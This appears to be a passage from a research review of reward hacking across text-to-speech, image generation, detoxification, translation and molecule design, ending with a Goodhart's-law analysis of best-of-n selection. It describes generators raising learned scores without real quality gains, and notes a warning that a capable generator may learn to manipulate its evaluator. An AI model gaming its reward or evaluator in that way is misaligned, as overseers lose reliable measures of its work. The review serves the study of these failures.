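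Wang and colleagues tested the new reward model's robustness on three collections of human speech. Its accuracy rose from 66.0% to 68.0% on IEMOCAP, from 50.9% to 54.8% on MER2023, a Mandarin set, and from 64.4% to 81.7% on the Mandarin part of ESD. The improvement on IEMOCAP is encouraging because its speech is in English. However, none of these recordings contains the artefacts that caused the trouble, so the test can't show whether clicks still earn a reward. Scoring the clicking clips with both the old and the new reward model would have tested this more directly.

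The test also doesn't separate the effect of the three changes from that of the new training data. Every improved version of the reward model had trained on the human-labelled recordings, and Wang and colleagues did not include a version that trained on them without the changes. Some of the gain, especially in Mandarin, may come from better labels.

Rewarding emotion without rewarding correct content can also make the spoken words less accurate. When Nie and colleagues removed the content rewards from HPRO, its word error rate rose from 4.02% to 13.61%, and its emotion-similarity score fell from 0.672 to 0.584. They also built their own imitation of DiffRO because its code was not public. This version included a content reward and had a word error rate of 4.35%, only slightly worse than HPRO's.

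### Can a reward for clear words flatten the voice?

Rewarding correct transcription looks safer than rewarding emotion, since people largely agree on which words a clip contains. Two studies from September 2025, *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (Shin, Ahn and colleagues) and *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models* (Liu, Hu and colleagues), used nearly identical transcription rewards.

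Both used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The generator reads the same sentence several times, eight in Liu and colleagues' study, and each clip i receives a reward Rᵢ. The algorithm then calculates

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

over the group. It makes clips with a positive A more likely and the others less likely.

The reward combines two measurements from a speech recogniser. The first is the CER. The second is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is low when the recogniser considers the correct transcript probable. Both teams converted these into values between 0 and 1 and took a weighted harmonic mean:

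R = 1 / (0.6 / R_CER + 0.4 / R_NLL).

The harmonic mean is low whenever either value is low, so a clip with wrong words scores low even if the recogniser is confident. Liu and colleagues found that most clips already had a perfect R_CER, so only the likelihood distinguished between them. Neither measurement directly rewards natural pitch or rhythm.

Shin and colleagues built a Korean call-centre voice by training Llasa-1B, an open TTS model, on 36,000 hours of Korean speech and then on 18 hours of one woman talking to customers. GRPO then lowered the character error rate from 2.90% to 2.20%, but the voice's pitch varied less and it became close to monotone. In blind comparisons, 27 people chose the clip with the more natural pitch and flow. Their votes gave the original voice an Elo rating of 1150 and the GRPO-trained voice a rating of 754. On the usual Elo scale, the original would win about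 91% of comparisons between the two.

Liu and colleagues tried the reward on CosyVoice 2 and Llasa-1B. For CosyVoice 2, ten native speakers of each language rated naturalness, and the ratings rose significantly in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and English, where the average went from 4.22 to 4.43. For Llasa-1B, the error rate fell sharply, but listeners heard no significant improvement in naturalness.

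| Starting model | Error rate before and after | Listeners' reaction | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llasa-1B adapted to Korean calls (Shin and colleagues) | 2.90% to 2.20% | Strongly preferred the version before GRPO | 1.6 million prompts |
| CosyVoice 2 (Liu and colleagues) | Chinese 1.41% to 1.07%, English 2.46% to 2.30% | Higher naturalness in all four languages | 4,000 sentences |
| Llasa-1B (Liu and colleagues) | Chinese 7.73% to 1.30%, English 4.95% to 2.17% | No significant gain in naturalness | About 3,600 sentences |

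One possible explanation is the starting error rate. If a generator often mispronounces or skips words, correcting these mistakes should please listeners. If it makes few mistakes, the easiest remaining way to raise the reward may be to speak more evenly, which could make the speech easier for the recogniser to transcribe but duller to listen to.

The results do not support this hypothesis. CosyVoice 2 began with lower error rates in Chinese and English than Shin and colleagues' voice, but its naturalness still improved. Llasa-1B began with much higher error rates and so had the most mistakes to correct, but it did not sound significantly more natural afterwards. CosyVoice 2 began with high error rates in Japanese (12.45%) and Korean (8.58%), so the hypothesis might explain the gains in those languages. Any comparison of starting points is rough because the figures come from different languages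 and test sentences.

The amount of training is a more promising explanation. Shin and colleagues used 400 times as many prompts as Liu and colleagues, who also applied a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1. Shin and colleagues' longer run may have continued well after better pronunciation stopped helping. The type of generator could matter too. Llasa's tokens determine the sound almost directly, whereas CosyVoice 2 adds much of the acoustic detail in a later stage that GRPO did not train. The two studies also asked different questions: Shin and colleagues asked specifically about pitch and flow, while Liu and colleagues asked about overall naturalness. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

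Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) got a result between the other two. In *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model*, they rewarded the model for correct words and similarity to the target speaker. Its average error rate over nine languages fell from 5.41% to 5.01%, but listeners in blind comparisons rated the voice about the same as before.

### Adding speaker similarity, and asking people instead

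Shin and colleagues added a second reward, speaker similarity, hoping to restore the lost expression. This reward compares an embedding of the generated voice with one of the target speaker. The similarity scores rose, but the CER jumped to 42.63%. The system still spoke the requested words but often failed to stop afterwards.

Listeners nevertheless rated this version above the monotone one. The CER therefore favoured the voice that people liked least and made one they liked slightly more look by far the worst.

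The team then replaced the automatic reward with human choices. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), people hear two clips of the same sentence and choose the better one. For a preferred clip y⁺ and a rejected clip y⁻, training minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺) / π(y⁻)) − log(π_ref(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁻)) ] ),

where π is the probability that the generator gives to a clip, π_ref is the probability before this round of training, σ is the logistic function and β controls the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the generator comes to favour the preferred clip more than it did before. Shin and colleagues ran three rounds with 200 new pairs each, starting every round from the result of the last.

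| Version | CER | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO or DPO | 2.90% | 1150 |
| GRPO, transcription reward | 2.20% | 754 |
| GRPO, with speaker similarity | 42.63% | 879 |
| Human preferences, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| Human preferences, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| Human preferences, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |

Every round of preference training scored far above the GRPO versions. Shin and colleagues say that preference training restores natural prosody, the pitch and rhythm of speech, but the first round started from the original voice, which had never become monotone. The original voice is therefore the fairer comparison, and only the second round beat it. Its 40-point lead corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons, which could easily be chance with 596 votes spread over nine systems.

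The study is good evidence that 600 human choices can train a voice without making it monotonous, but weaker evidence that they improve it. Shin and colleagues suggest that later rounds helped less because the generated clips had become more alike, so each choice carried less information.

### Which rewards do speech systems of late 2026 use?

Correct words and speaker similarity are still the most common rewards. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* weights them equally. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026), from the Chinese retailer JD.com, weights correct words five times as heavily as similarity for the first few hundred steps and then reverses the ratio, because the transcription reward becomes less informative. *M5-TTS* (2026) rewards similarity and suitable pauses, and uses transcription errors to find the parts of a clip that went wrong.

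Shin and colleagues' failure with speaker similarity was not inevitable. In *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026), GRPO improved both word accuracy and similarity when it left the component that produces the coarse mel-spectrogram unchanged. When GRPO trained that component as well, all four reported scores got worse.

Circular evaluation also continues in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same speech recogniser and speaker model for its rewards and its benchmark, except that a different recogniser checks English transcription. Training against these rewards lowered the average transcription error from 8.00% to 6.71% and raised speaker similarity from 79.8 to 81.2. Real recordings scored worse on both measures, at 9.49% and 73.8.

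A generator can outscore recordings of real people without exploiting the scorer, because real speech contains noise and mumbling that a synthesiser can leave out. ZONOS3-Mini already outscored the recordings before this stage of training, as did several other systems on the same benchmark. But once a generator scores higher than real speech, a further increase is weak evidence that the voice sounds better.

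*Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes a reward model trained on experts' demonstrations of how to speak to older adults. The model gave generated speech scores of about 3.5 and 3.7, compared with 2.7 for real speech, but older listeners gave the system trained on this reward one of the lowest ratings in the test. The experts had spoken slowly, and the generator had learned to stretch its speech and insert too many pauses.

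The opposite problem, speech that ends too early, can arise without a classifier. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a TTS model for token sequences to which it already gave a high probability. Some clips then ended abruptly, probably because a sequence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a shorter sequence tends to score higher.

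Several teams now limit such effects directly. Clark and colleagues penalise clips more than 1.35 times as long as the original recording. They also discard groups of clips whose rewards are nearly equal, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group and would turn trivial differences into strong training signals.

A scorer left out of the reward can reveal side effects of training. *GROW* (2026) used UTMOS this way. In a comparison system trained with GRPO, word accuracy and speaker similarity improved while the average UTMOS score fell. The paper attributes the fall to random noise that this form of GRPO adds during sampling. This explanation is plausible because UTMOS is good at detecting ordinary noise.

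Some newer rewards target delivery. *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, uses one model to describe each generated clip in words and another to score how well the description matches the user's instruction. For speech, the reward is

R = (s / 100) · exp(−3e),

where s is the matching score from 0 to 100 and e is the transcription error rate. If e exceeds 0.5, the reward is zero. Multiplying the two parts prevents a clip with the right style and the wrong words from earning a high reward. StepFun's team used human comparisons to evaluate how natural the speech sounded, explaining that a flat voice can still achieve a low CER. Listeners chose StepAudio 3 Gen in 82% of its comparisons with five commercial systems, though this result reflects the whole system and not just the reward.

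In *EmphTTS*, Li, Silas and colleagues (2026) added a reward for stressing the right word. One emphasis detector supplied the reward and another graded the results, although overlapping teams had built the two. On the second detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, EmphTTS scored 0.75 and Qwen3-TTS scored 0.63. But listeners preferred EmphTTS in 45.7% of trials and Qwen3-TTS in 44.8%. Li and colleagues suggest that overall speech quality also influenced these choices. Grading with a separate detector makes the evaluation less circular, but it still measures only emphasis.

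Cai and colleagues had listeners compare six TTS systems reading the same sentences in the same voices, and placed matching human recordings at the top of the ranking. They trained a reward model on the rankings of four of the systems, and it also placed the other two at the right level. To keep it from simply recognising each system, the team removed the pauses from all the clips and penalised remaining score differences between systems. Adding this reward clearly improved listeners' ratings, which rewards for words and speaker similarity had not done, and the average error rate fell further, to 4.86%. The team did not check for buzzing or other audio artefacts.

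## Do images, text and molecules show the same failure?

Training against a classifier also causes problems outside speech, though the problems differ. Image generators have raised their scores while still drawing malformed objects. Efforts to make language models less toxic succeeded by human standards but also suppressed harmless writing by and about minority groups. In drug design, a molecule that scores highly on one classifier may score poorly on another built for the same purpose.

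### What three image rewards favoured

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained separate copies of Janus-Pro, an open model that generates images from text, with different rewards. The first was the Human Preference Score (HPS), a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between images. The second came from Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the objects named in the prompt. It plays a similar role to the detector in GenEval, which underrates newer generators even when they aren't trained on its scores. The third was ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. Hong and colleagues also tried combining HPS with the detector.

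Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, during which the images were scored by eight automatic scorers. Training with HPS raised HPS and a separate aesthetic score, but lowered the scores for showing the right objects and matching the prompt. Training with the detector or ORM raised the score used as the reward, but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a score for predicted image quality. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not improve steadily under any reward. In the HPS run, scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

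The images changed in ways that fit these scores. Training with HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, which suggests that people had tended to prefer bright images in the HPS training data. Training with the detector or ORM produced plain scenes with the requested objects in the middle, where they are easy to find. Combining HPS with the detector made training more stable, but the colours remained unrealistic.

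Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, found a similar conflict when they optimised an image generator for CLIP score alone. After 200 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 3.4%, while two predictors of human preference, HPS and HP, had barely changed. By step 400, the CLIP score had risen by 7.27%, but HPS had fallen by 2.78% and HP by 4.38%.

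The score from a fourth scorer, ICT, rose by 6.16% over the same 400 steps. On existing images, ICT predicted people's choices 87.6% of the time and HP 88.5%, so the two seemed about equally trustworthy. But their scores moved in opposite directions once the generator changed, and only human judges could have settled which was right.

### Why the rewards missed malformed objects

Janus-Pro also drew objects that could not exist under every reward. Hong and colleagues show misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. They collected 202 pairs of images to test whether the scorers could detect such artefacts. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, and people had judged that only one contained artefacts. In the table, a tie counts as half a correct answer.

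| Scorer | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Image with artefacts scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS (preference) | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM (prompt match) | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO (objects) | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward (quality and match) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
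| ImageReward (preference) | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

The scorers in the middle of the table reach similar accuracies for different reasons. HPS and DeQA always scored one image higher than the other, but their choices were little better than chance. The detector and ORM usually gave both images the same score. For a prompt about a bird above a pair of scissors, the detector gave the clean image and the distorted one full marks, presumably because it could find both objects in each. When the detector did score one image higher, it was right in 46 of 59 cases. Training a generator with the detector therefore does little to reward distorted objects or to penalise them.

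MANIQA and the Aesthetic Score are more worrying as rewards because they scored the distorted image higher in about 60% of pairs, which is more than chance would explain.

ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own scorer. It shows an image to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, and asks whether the image contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is

R = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no)),

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the model gives to each answer. The team did not retrain the model. They started with a one-line question, and an automatic procedure repeatedly revised the wording in response to the model's mistakes on about 200 labelled examples. The final version tells the model to look for odd lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate surrealism. Hong and colleagues don't say whether the 202 test pairs were separate from these examples,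 so the 80% may be somewhat flattering.

### Did adding ArtifactReward help?

Hong and colleagues then repeated the training with ArtifactReward added to each of the original rewards. They used WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates images, to compare the results for Janus-Pro models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. These are the realism ratings.

| Reward | 1B, alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
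|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

Realism improved in every comparison. Ratings of how well images matched their prompts mostly improved too, but by less. Aesthetic ratings fell when the original reward included HPS (from 0.612 to 0.547 for the small model trained on HPS), as one would expect if the images lost some of their exaggerated colour.

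GPT-4o rated the small model's images as more realistic after training than before, whichever of the four original rewards was used. For the larger model, two of the rewards raised the realism rating, while HPS and the detector lowered it. Many of the malformed objects may therefore be faults that Janus-Pro already had and that the rewards failed to correct. This is still reward hacking in the broad sense, since the rewards rose without fixing the objects. It differs from the clicks in emotional speech, which training seems to have introduced.

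Models rather than people judged the final images. GPT-4o rated them for WISE, and other multimodal models rated them for two more benchmarks. One of those two benchmarks showed large gains in faithfulness, from 0.757 to 0.930 for the small model trained with HPS. The other showed small gains, and none for the larger model trained with HPS and the detector. The judging models were not used in training, so these results are more convincing than a rise in ArtifactReward would be. But they are vision-language models, like ArtifactReward, and could miss the same defects.

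### Does classifier guidance fool the metrics?

A classifier can also push an image towards a higher score while the generator is drawing it. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little at each step, using a network that predicts how much of the current image is noise. In classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021, a separate classifier adjusts each prediction:

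ε̃ = ε(z, c) − w · σ · ∇ log p(c | z).

Here z is the partly noisy image, c is the desired class, ε is the network's noise prediction, σ is the noise level and w sets the strength of the guidance. The last term is the direction of change in the image that would raise the classifier's confidence in c. Overall, guidance multiplies each image's probability by approximately p(c | z)^w. If the classifier gives "malamute" a probability of 0.9 for one image and 0.45 for another, guidance doubles the first image's probability relative to the second when w is 1, and multiplies it by 16 when w is 4.

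Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, pointed out that classifier guidance follows a classifier's gradient, as adversarial attacks do. The usual metrics for generated images, the Inception Score and FID, also rely on a classifier, so guidance might improve them by adding patterns that classifiers respond to, without making the images better. The metrics' classifier, the Inception network, is not the one used for guidance, but images that fool one classifier sometimes fool another.

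Their test was to remove the classifier. They trained a diffusion model that usually received the class label but sometimes had to work without it, and then combined its two predictions:

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z).

This moves the image towards the model's prediction for the class and away from its prediction for images in general. The results below are for ImageNet pictures of 128 × 128 pixels.

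| Guidance strength w | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier guidance reached an FID of 2.97. Ho and Salimans showed that similar gains are possible without attacking an image classifier, so the adversarial explanation is unnecessary. It may still be right for images made with classifier guidance, because Ho and Salimans did not examine whether those images contained adversarial patterns.

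The table also shows that a metric can mislead without any attack. As guidance strength rose from 0.3 to 4, the Inception Score more than doubled while FID became almost nine times worse. Ho and Salimans observed that strong guidance made individual images clearer but less varied, often with saturated colours. The Inception Score does not penalise that loss of variety within a class.

The name "classifier-free" is also slightly misleading. If both noise predictions were exact, their difference would give the gradient of an implicit classifier, which scores an image by how much more probable it is with the label than without it. This classifier resembles the generative classifiers that Li and colleagues found less prone to shortcuts. Ho and Salimans add that a real network's predictions are inexact, and their difference need not match the gradient of any classifier.

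Later work found that the choice of guiding classifier matters. In *GradCheck* (2024), an ordinary classifier's gradients pointed in almost random directions during most of the denoising. With an adversarially robust classifier, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher and FID was 100 points lower. Accuracy was measured by the same classifier that guided the images, so the ordinary classifier's problem was guidance too weak to raise even its own score reliably, not exploitation. The benefit was much smaller in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022). On the small CIFAR-10 photographs, a robust classifier did better than an ordinary one at every guidance strength, but the best FID was 7.58, compared with 7.67 without guidance.

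*NatADiff* (2025) uses guidance to create images that a classifier will mislabel. Stronger guidance fooled the classifier more often and made the images less varied. The paper concludes that adversarial and ordinary guidance work by the same mechanism, which supports Ho and Salimans's analogy. But ordinary guidance pushes an image towards the class it is supposed to show, so the shared mechanism doesn't mean that ordinary guided images are deceptive.

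### Toxicity classifiers and harmless text

Making a language model less toxic requires lowering a classifier's score instead of raising it. In an early study, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried three ways to do this with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. First, they removed web pages with high toxicity scores from its training data. Second, they generated up to four continuations of each prompt, stopping if one scored very low and otherwise keeping the lowest-scoring one. Third, they used a small classifier inside the model to steer its internal state away from toxic text.

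Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on online comments, scored the training data for filtering and the continuations in the main automatic test. A separate classifier chose between continuations. When the original model made 25 attempts at continuing a toxic prompt, there was an 87% chance that Perspective would label at least one of them toxic. With the strictest data filter and the separate classifier choosing between continuations, the chance fell to 8%.

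Human raters confirmed the improvement, generally giving lower average toxicity ratings to the methods with lower average Perspective scores. If the language model had mainly learned to produce toxic text that the classifier missed, the human ratings would not have followed the scores so closely.

After strong detoxification, the Perspective score became much less informative about the outputs it still flagged. Welbl and colleagues found that people considered most continuations with a score above 0.75 to be harmless.

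Label shift would cause some of this even if the classifier worked as before. As toxic texts become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the texts the classifier flags, as with the customer-service voice that seldom sounded angry. Trying to remove the last few flagged outputs would then mostly remove harmless text.

The false alarms were unevenly spread. Of the most heavily filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, 30.2% contained the word "gay". According to *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), toxicity datasets often contain spurious correlations between the toxic label and African-American English or mentions of minority identities. A classifier that learns these correlations has learned a shortcut, and a language model trained to avoid its high scores will tend to avoid that dialect and those mentions.

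Welbl and colleagues measured this effect by how well each model predicted existing texts. Filtering the training data made predictions worse for all groups, but the loss was greater for:

- text about female actors than about male actors, although the original model had predicted both equally well
- text about marginalised ethnic groups than about European Americans, with the largest loss for text about Hispanic Americans
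- tweets in African-American English than tweets in white-aligned English, even though the original model was already worse at predicting the former.

Perspective also gave a misleading comparison of the filtered model's responses to tweets in African-American English and white-aligned English. It labelled at least one of 25 continuations toxic for 22% of the African-American English prompts and 14% of the white-aligned ones, but human raters found similar, very low levels of toxicity for both. The comparison is rough because there were only 100 samples for each combination of model and dialect.

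Some errors arose because the standard test cut off each continuation after 20 tokens, sometimes in the middle of a word, leaving a fragment that could look like an insult. Human and automatic judgements agreed more when Welbl and colleagues used longer texts.

Developers have since turned to preference models and other language models for rewards. Wang and colleagues warn that a language model used as a judge passes on its blind spots and linguistic biases. The raters' dialects and the topics they misjudge therefore still matter, even without a toxicity classifier.

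### Translation systems that choose by metric

A machine translation system can optimise directly for a learned metric by translating a sentence many times and submitting the version that the metric scores highest. These metrics are models trained on people's ratings of translations. Some compare a translation with a human reference, while quality estimation models use only the original sentence and the translation.

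Quality estimation can rank the candidates directly, as in best-of-n selection. Minimum Bayes risk decoding instead treats the other candidates as substitutes for a human reference and chooses

y* = argmaxᵧ Σ u(y, y′),

where u(y, y′) is the metric's score for candidate y when candidate y′ is the reference, and the sum covers all the candidates. A translation wins by being close, according to the metric, to what the system usually produces. If the same metric or a similar one later compares systems, those that selected their outputs in this way have an advantage that may not reflect better translations.

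The organisers of the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) allowed for this in 2025. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that its early automatic ranking might favour systems using either method, and said that an official ranking based on human evaluation would replace it. Professional annotators then judged the translations, as *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports. The warning doesn't give the size of the likely bias.

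A year earlier, the organisers had tried to limit such problems by averaging two metrics built on different models. *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024) explains that each could compensate for a weakness in the other. A metric that relies on a human reference is less reliable when the reference is poor, while quality estimation can give a good score to a translation in the wrong language. A system can still benefit from any mistake that both metrics make.

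Optimising for a metric can also produce real improvements. Direct Quality Optimization, a variant of DPO described in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025), replaces human preferences with a quality estimation model. Human evaluation confirmed that the translations improved. All the languages of a multilingual system benefited, even when the training covered only some of them, so the system probably learned more than tricks specific to the training languages.

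How well a metric works as a reward depends on how accurately it judges single passages, because the selection is made among them. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that, in a 2025 contest for automatic judges, large language models did well at ranking whole translation systems but were less accurate on single passages than older metrics that use human references. A working translation system has no such reference, so it can't use those metrics in the ordinary way. All the judges had difficulty remaining reliable across a wide range of languages.

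Despite these concerns, a learned metric sometimes serves as the official goal. WMT (2025) made the change in COMET, a widely used metric, the main measure of success for a task on correcting machine translations.

### Testing molecules with other classifiers

Chemists use classifiers to predict whether a molecule will act on a biological target, such as a protein involved in cancer. A generator can then search for molecules with high predicted activity. Making and testing these molecules is slow and expensive, so it helps to know beforehand whether a high score reflects real activity or a quirk of the classifier.

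Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, found a way to test this with the data they already had. They took three sets of molecules whose activity was known and split each set at random into two halves with the same proportion of active molecules. They then trained three classifiers:

| Classifier | Training data | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation classifier | First half | Supplies the reward |
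| Model control | First half, with a different random seed | Scores the results |
| Data control | Second half | Scores the results |

All three classifiers were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. A molecule's score was the share of trees that voted "active". Three methods then searched for molecules that the optimisation classifier would score highly.

If a molecule is active for reasons that can be learned from the data, all three classifiers should give it a high score. If the search exploits a quirk in how the random forest that guides it was trained, the model control should not give the molecule a high score. If the search exploits a coincidence in the first half of the data, such as a ring that does not affect activity but happens to occur in several active molecules, the model control may also score the molecule highly, but the data control should not.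 The comparison works because the controls predict the same property but do not influence the search.

The optimisation score rose steadily in these experiments, while the control scores levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting features specific to one classifier or one half of the data. They suggested stopping the search when the control scores stop rising.

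Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reproduced the result but questioned its explanation. They set aside a tenth of each dataset, added close chemical variants of those molecules, and scored them all with the three classifiers. The classifiers disagreed even though no optimiser was involved. For molecules with the highest optimisation scores, the data control score differed from the optimisation score by about 0.3 on average. In the set for EGFR, a protein targeted by cancer drugs, the data control gave less than 0.2 even to molecules that the optimisation classifier scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

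Picking the molecules that a single noisy classifier scores highest should therefore produce some gap. Langevin and colleagues calculated how large a gap this effect alone would produce. The control scores during the search did not fall below the expected range, so the original experiment can't show that optimisation made the classifiers disagree more.

They then built two tasks in which the classifiers agreed from the start. In one, they put similar molecules in both halves of the data. In the other, they used larger forests whose trees could not make rules for single molecules. The gap between optimisation and control scores largely disappeared. But they also started the search from molecules like those in the training data, whereas Renz and colleagues had started from a random sample of a large chemical database. So this experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

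The dispute is more about what causes the gap than what it means in practice. The datasets had only 667 to 842 molecules each, with as few as 40 active ones, and several equally accurate classifiers could give their highest scores to different molecules. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found in image classifiers. A chemist should not rely on the optimisation score alone, whether the search exploits a quirk or simply follows one of many possible classifiers.

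Agreement between the classifiers does not guarantee a good molecule either. In Langevin and colleagues' improved tasks, one search method still produced molecules with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and chains of sulphur atoms, which no chemist would consider promising drugs. All three classifiers used the small substructures in a molecule to predict only its activity. None measured whether the molecule was stable or could be made, just as Hong and colleagues' detector did not measure whether an object had a plausible shape.

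More recent work tries to keep the search where the predictions are reliable. In *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) searched for EGFR drugs that would also last in the body and pass through cell membranes. When they optimised the three predictions without restriction, the molecules scored well but looked nothing like known EGFR drugs. Their method rewards a molecule only if it is similar enough to the training data of every predictor, and adjusts the required similarity automatically. The resulting molecules shared a characteristic structure with known EGFR drugs and included an approved drug. The team did not make or test new molecules to confirm the other predictions.

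The problem can also arise with scores that are not learned classifiers. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a perspective on generative drug design, describes how a generator may exploit docking scores, which estimate how well a molecule fits a protein. It may raise the score by adding long, flexible chains that touch more of the protein but make the molecule harder to produce and less able to enter cells. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (2026) still lists reward exploitation as a risk for generators trained by reinforcement learning.

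## How does stronger optimisation widen the gap between score and quality?

Langevin and colleagues showed by calculation, for molecules, that picking the highest scores from a noisy classifier is enough to create a gap between the score and an independent check. The gap matters most when quality stops rising, or falls, while the score keeps going up. Whether that happens depends mainly on how large the classifier's rarest errors are and whether its errors grow on outputs unlike the training data.

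The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the law, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A quality predictor overrates some clips and underrates others, so the clip with the highest score is probably both good and overrated.

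In extremal Goodhart, selection moves outputs outside the range where score and quality were correlated. One example is the voice for older listeners, which learned to speak too slowly.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Angry speakers tend to be loud, so a classifier may give loud clips a higher anger score. Turning up the volume of a calm clip then raises the score without making the speaker sound angry.

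In adversarial Goodhart, someone exploits a metric for goals that differ from those of the people relying on it. If buyers compare TTS products by UTMOS score, a vendor can tune a product for UTMOS, which makes the comparison less informative. Wang and colleagues warn that a capable generator can also act as the adversary by learning to manipulate the evaluator.

### Picking the best of 100 clips

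The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a clip's score is

U = V + E,

where V is its true quality and E is the classifier's error. The two are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The developer generates 100 clips and keeps the one with the highest score.

The score has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the winning score averages 1.41 × 2.51 ≈ 3.55. Since quality and error have the same distribution, each accounts for half of any given score on average. The winning clip's quality is therefore about 1.77 above average, half the gain its score indicates. Choosing by true quality would have gained 2.51, so choosing by this noisy classifier achieves about 70% of the possible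 improvement.

More generally, the expected gain in quality is the gain in score multiplied by Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)). If the error's variance is 4 instead of 1, the score rises by 5.61 and quality by 1.12. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this formula for normal errors and, approximately, for small bounded ones, provided that quality is normal and independent of the error. Under these assumptions expected quality always rises with the score, so if it falls instead, at least one assumption must be wrong.

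### Rare large errors and errors outside the training data

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the error now exceeds x with probability 1/x², for every x above 1. Among 10,000 clips, about one will have an error above 100, while the best clip's quality is only about 4 above average. The clip with the largest error then gets the highest score, almost regardless of its quality.

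| Candidates | Score gain, normal errors | Quality gain, normal errors | Quality gain, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.03 |

When scoring errors are heavy-tailed, generating more candidates lowers the quality of the one with the highest score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove a similar result in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They show that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the distribution of quality, higher scores go with lower quality among the top scores. When errors are normally distributed, they find only a weak form of Goodhart's law.

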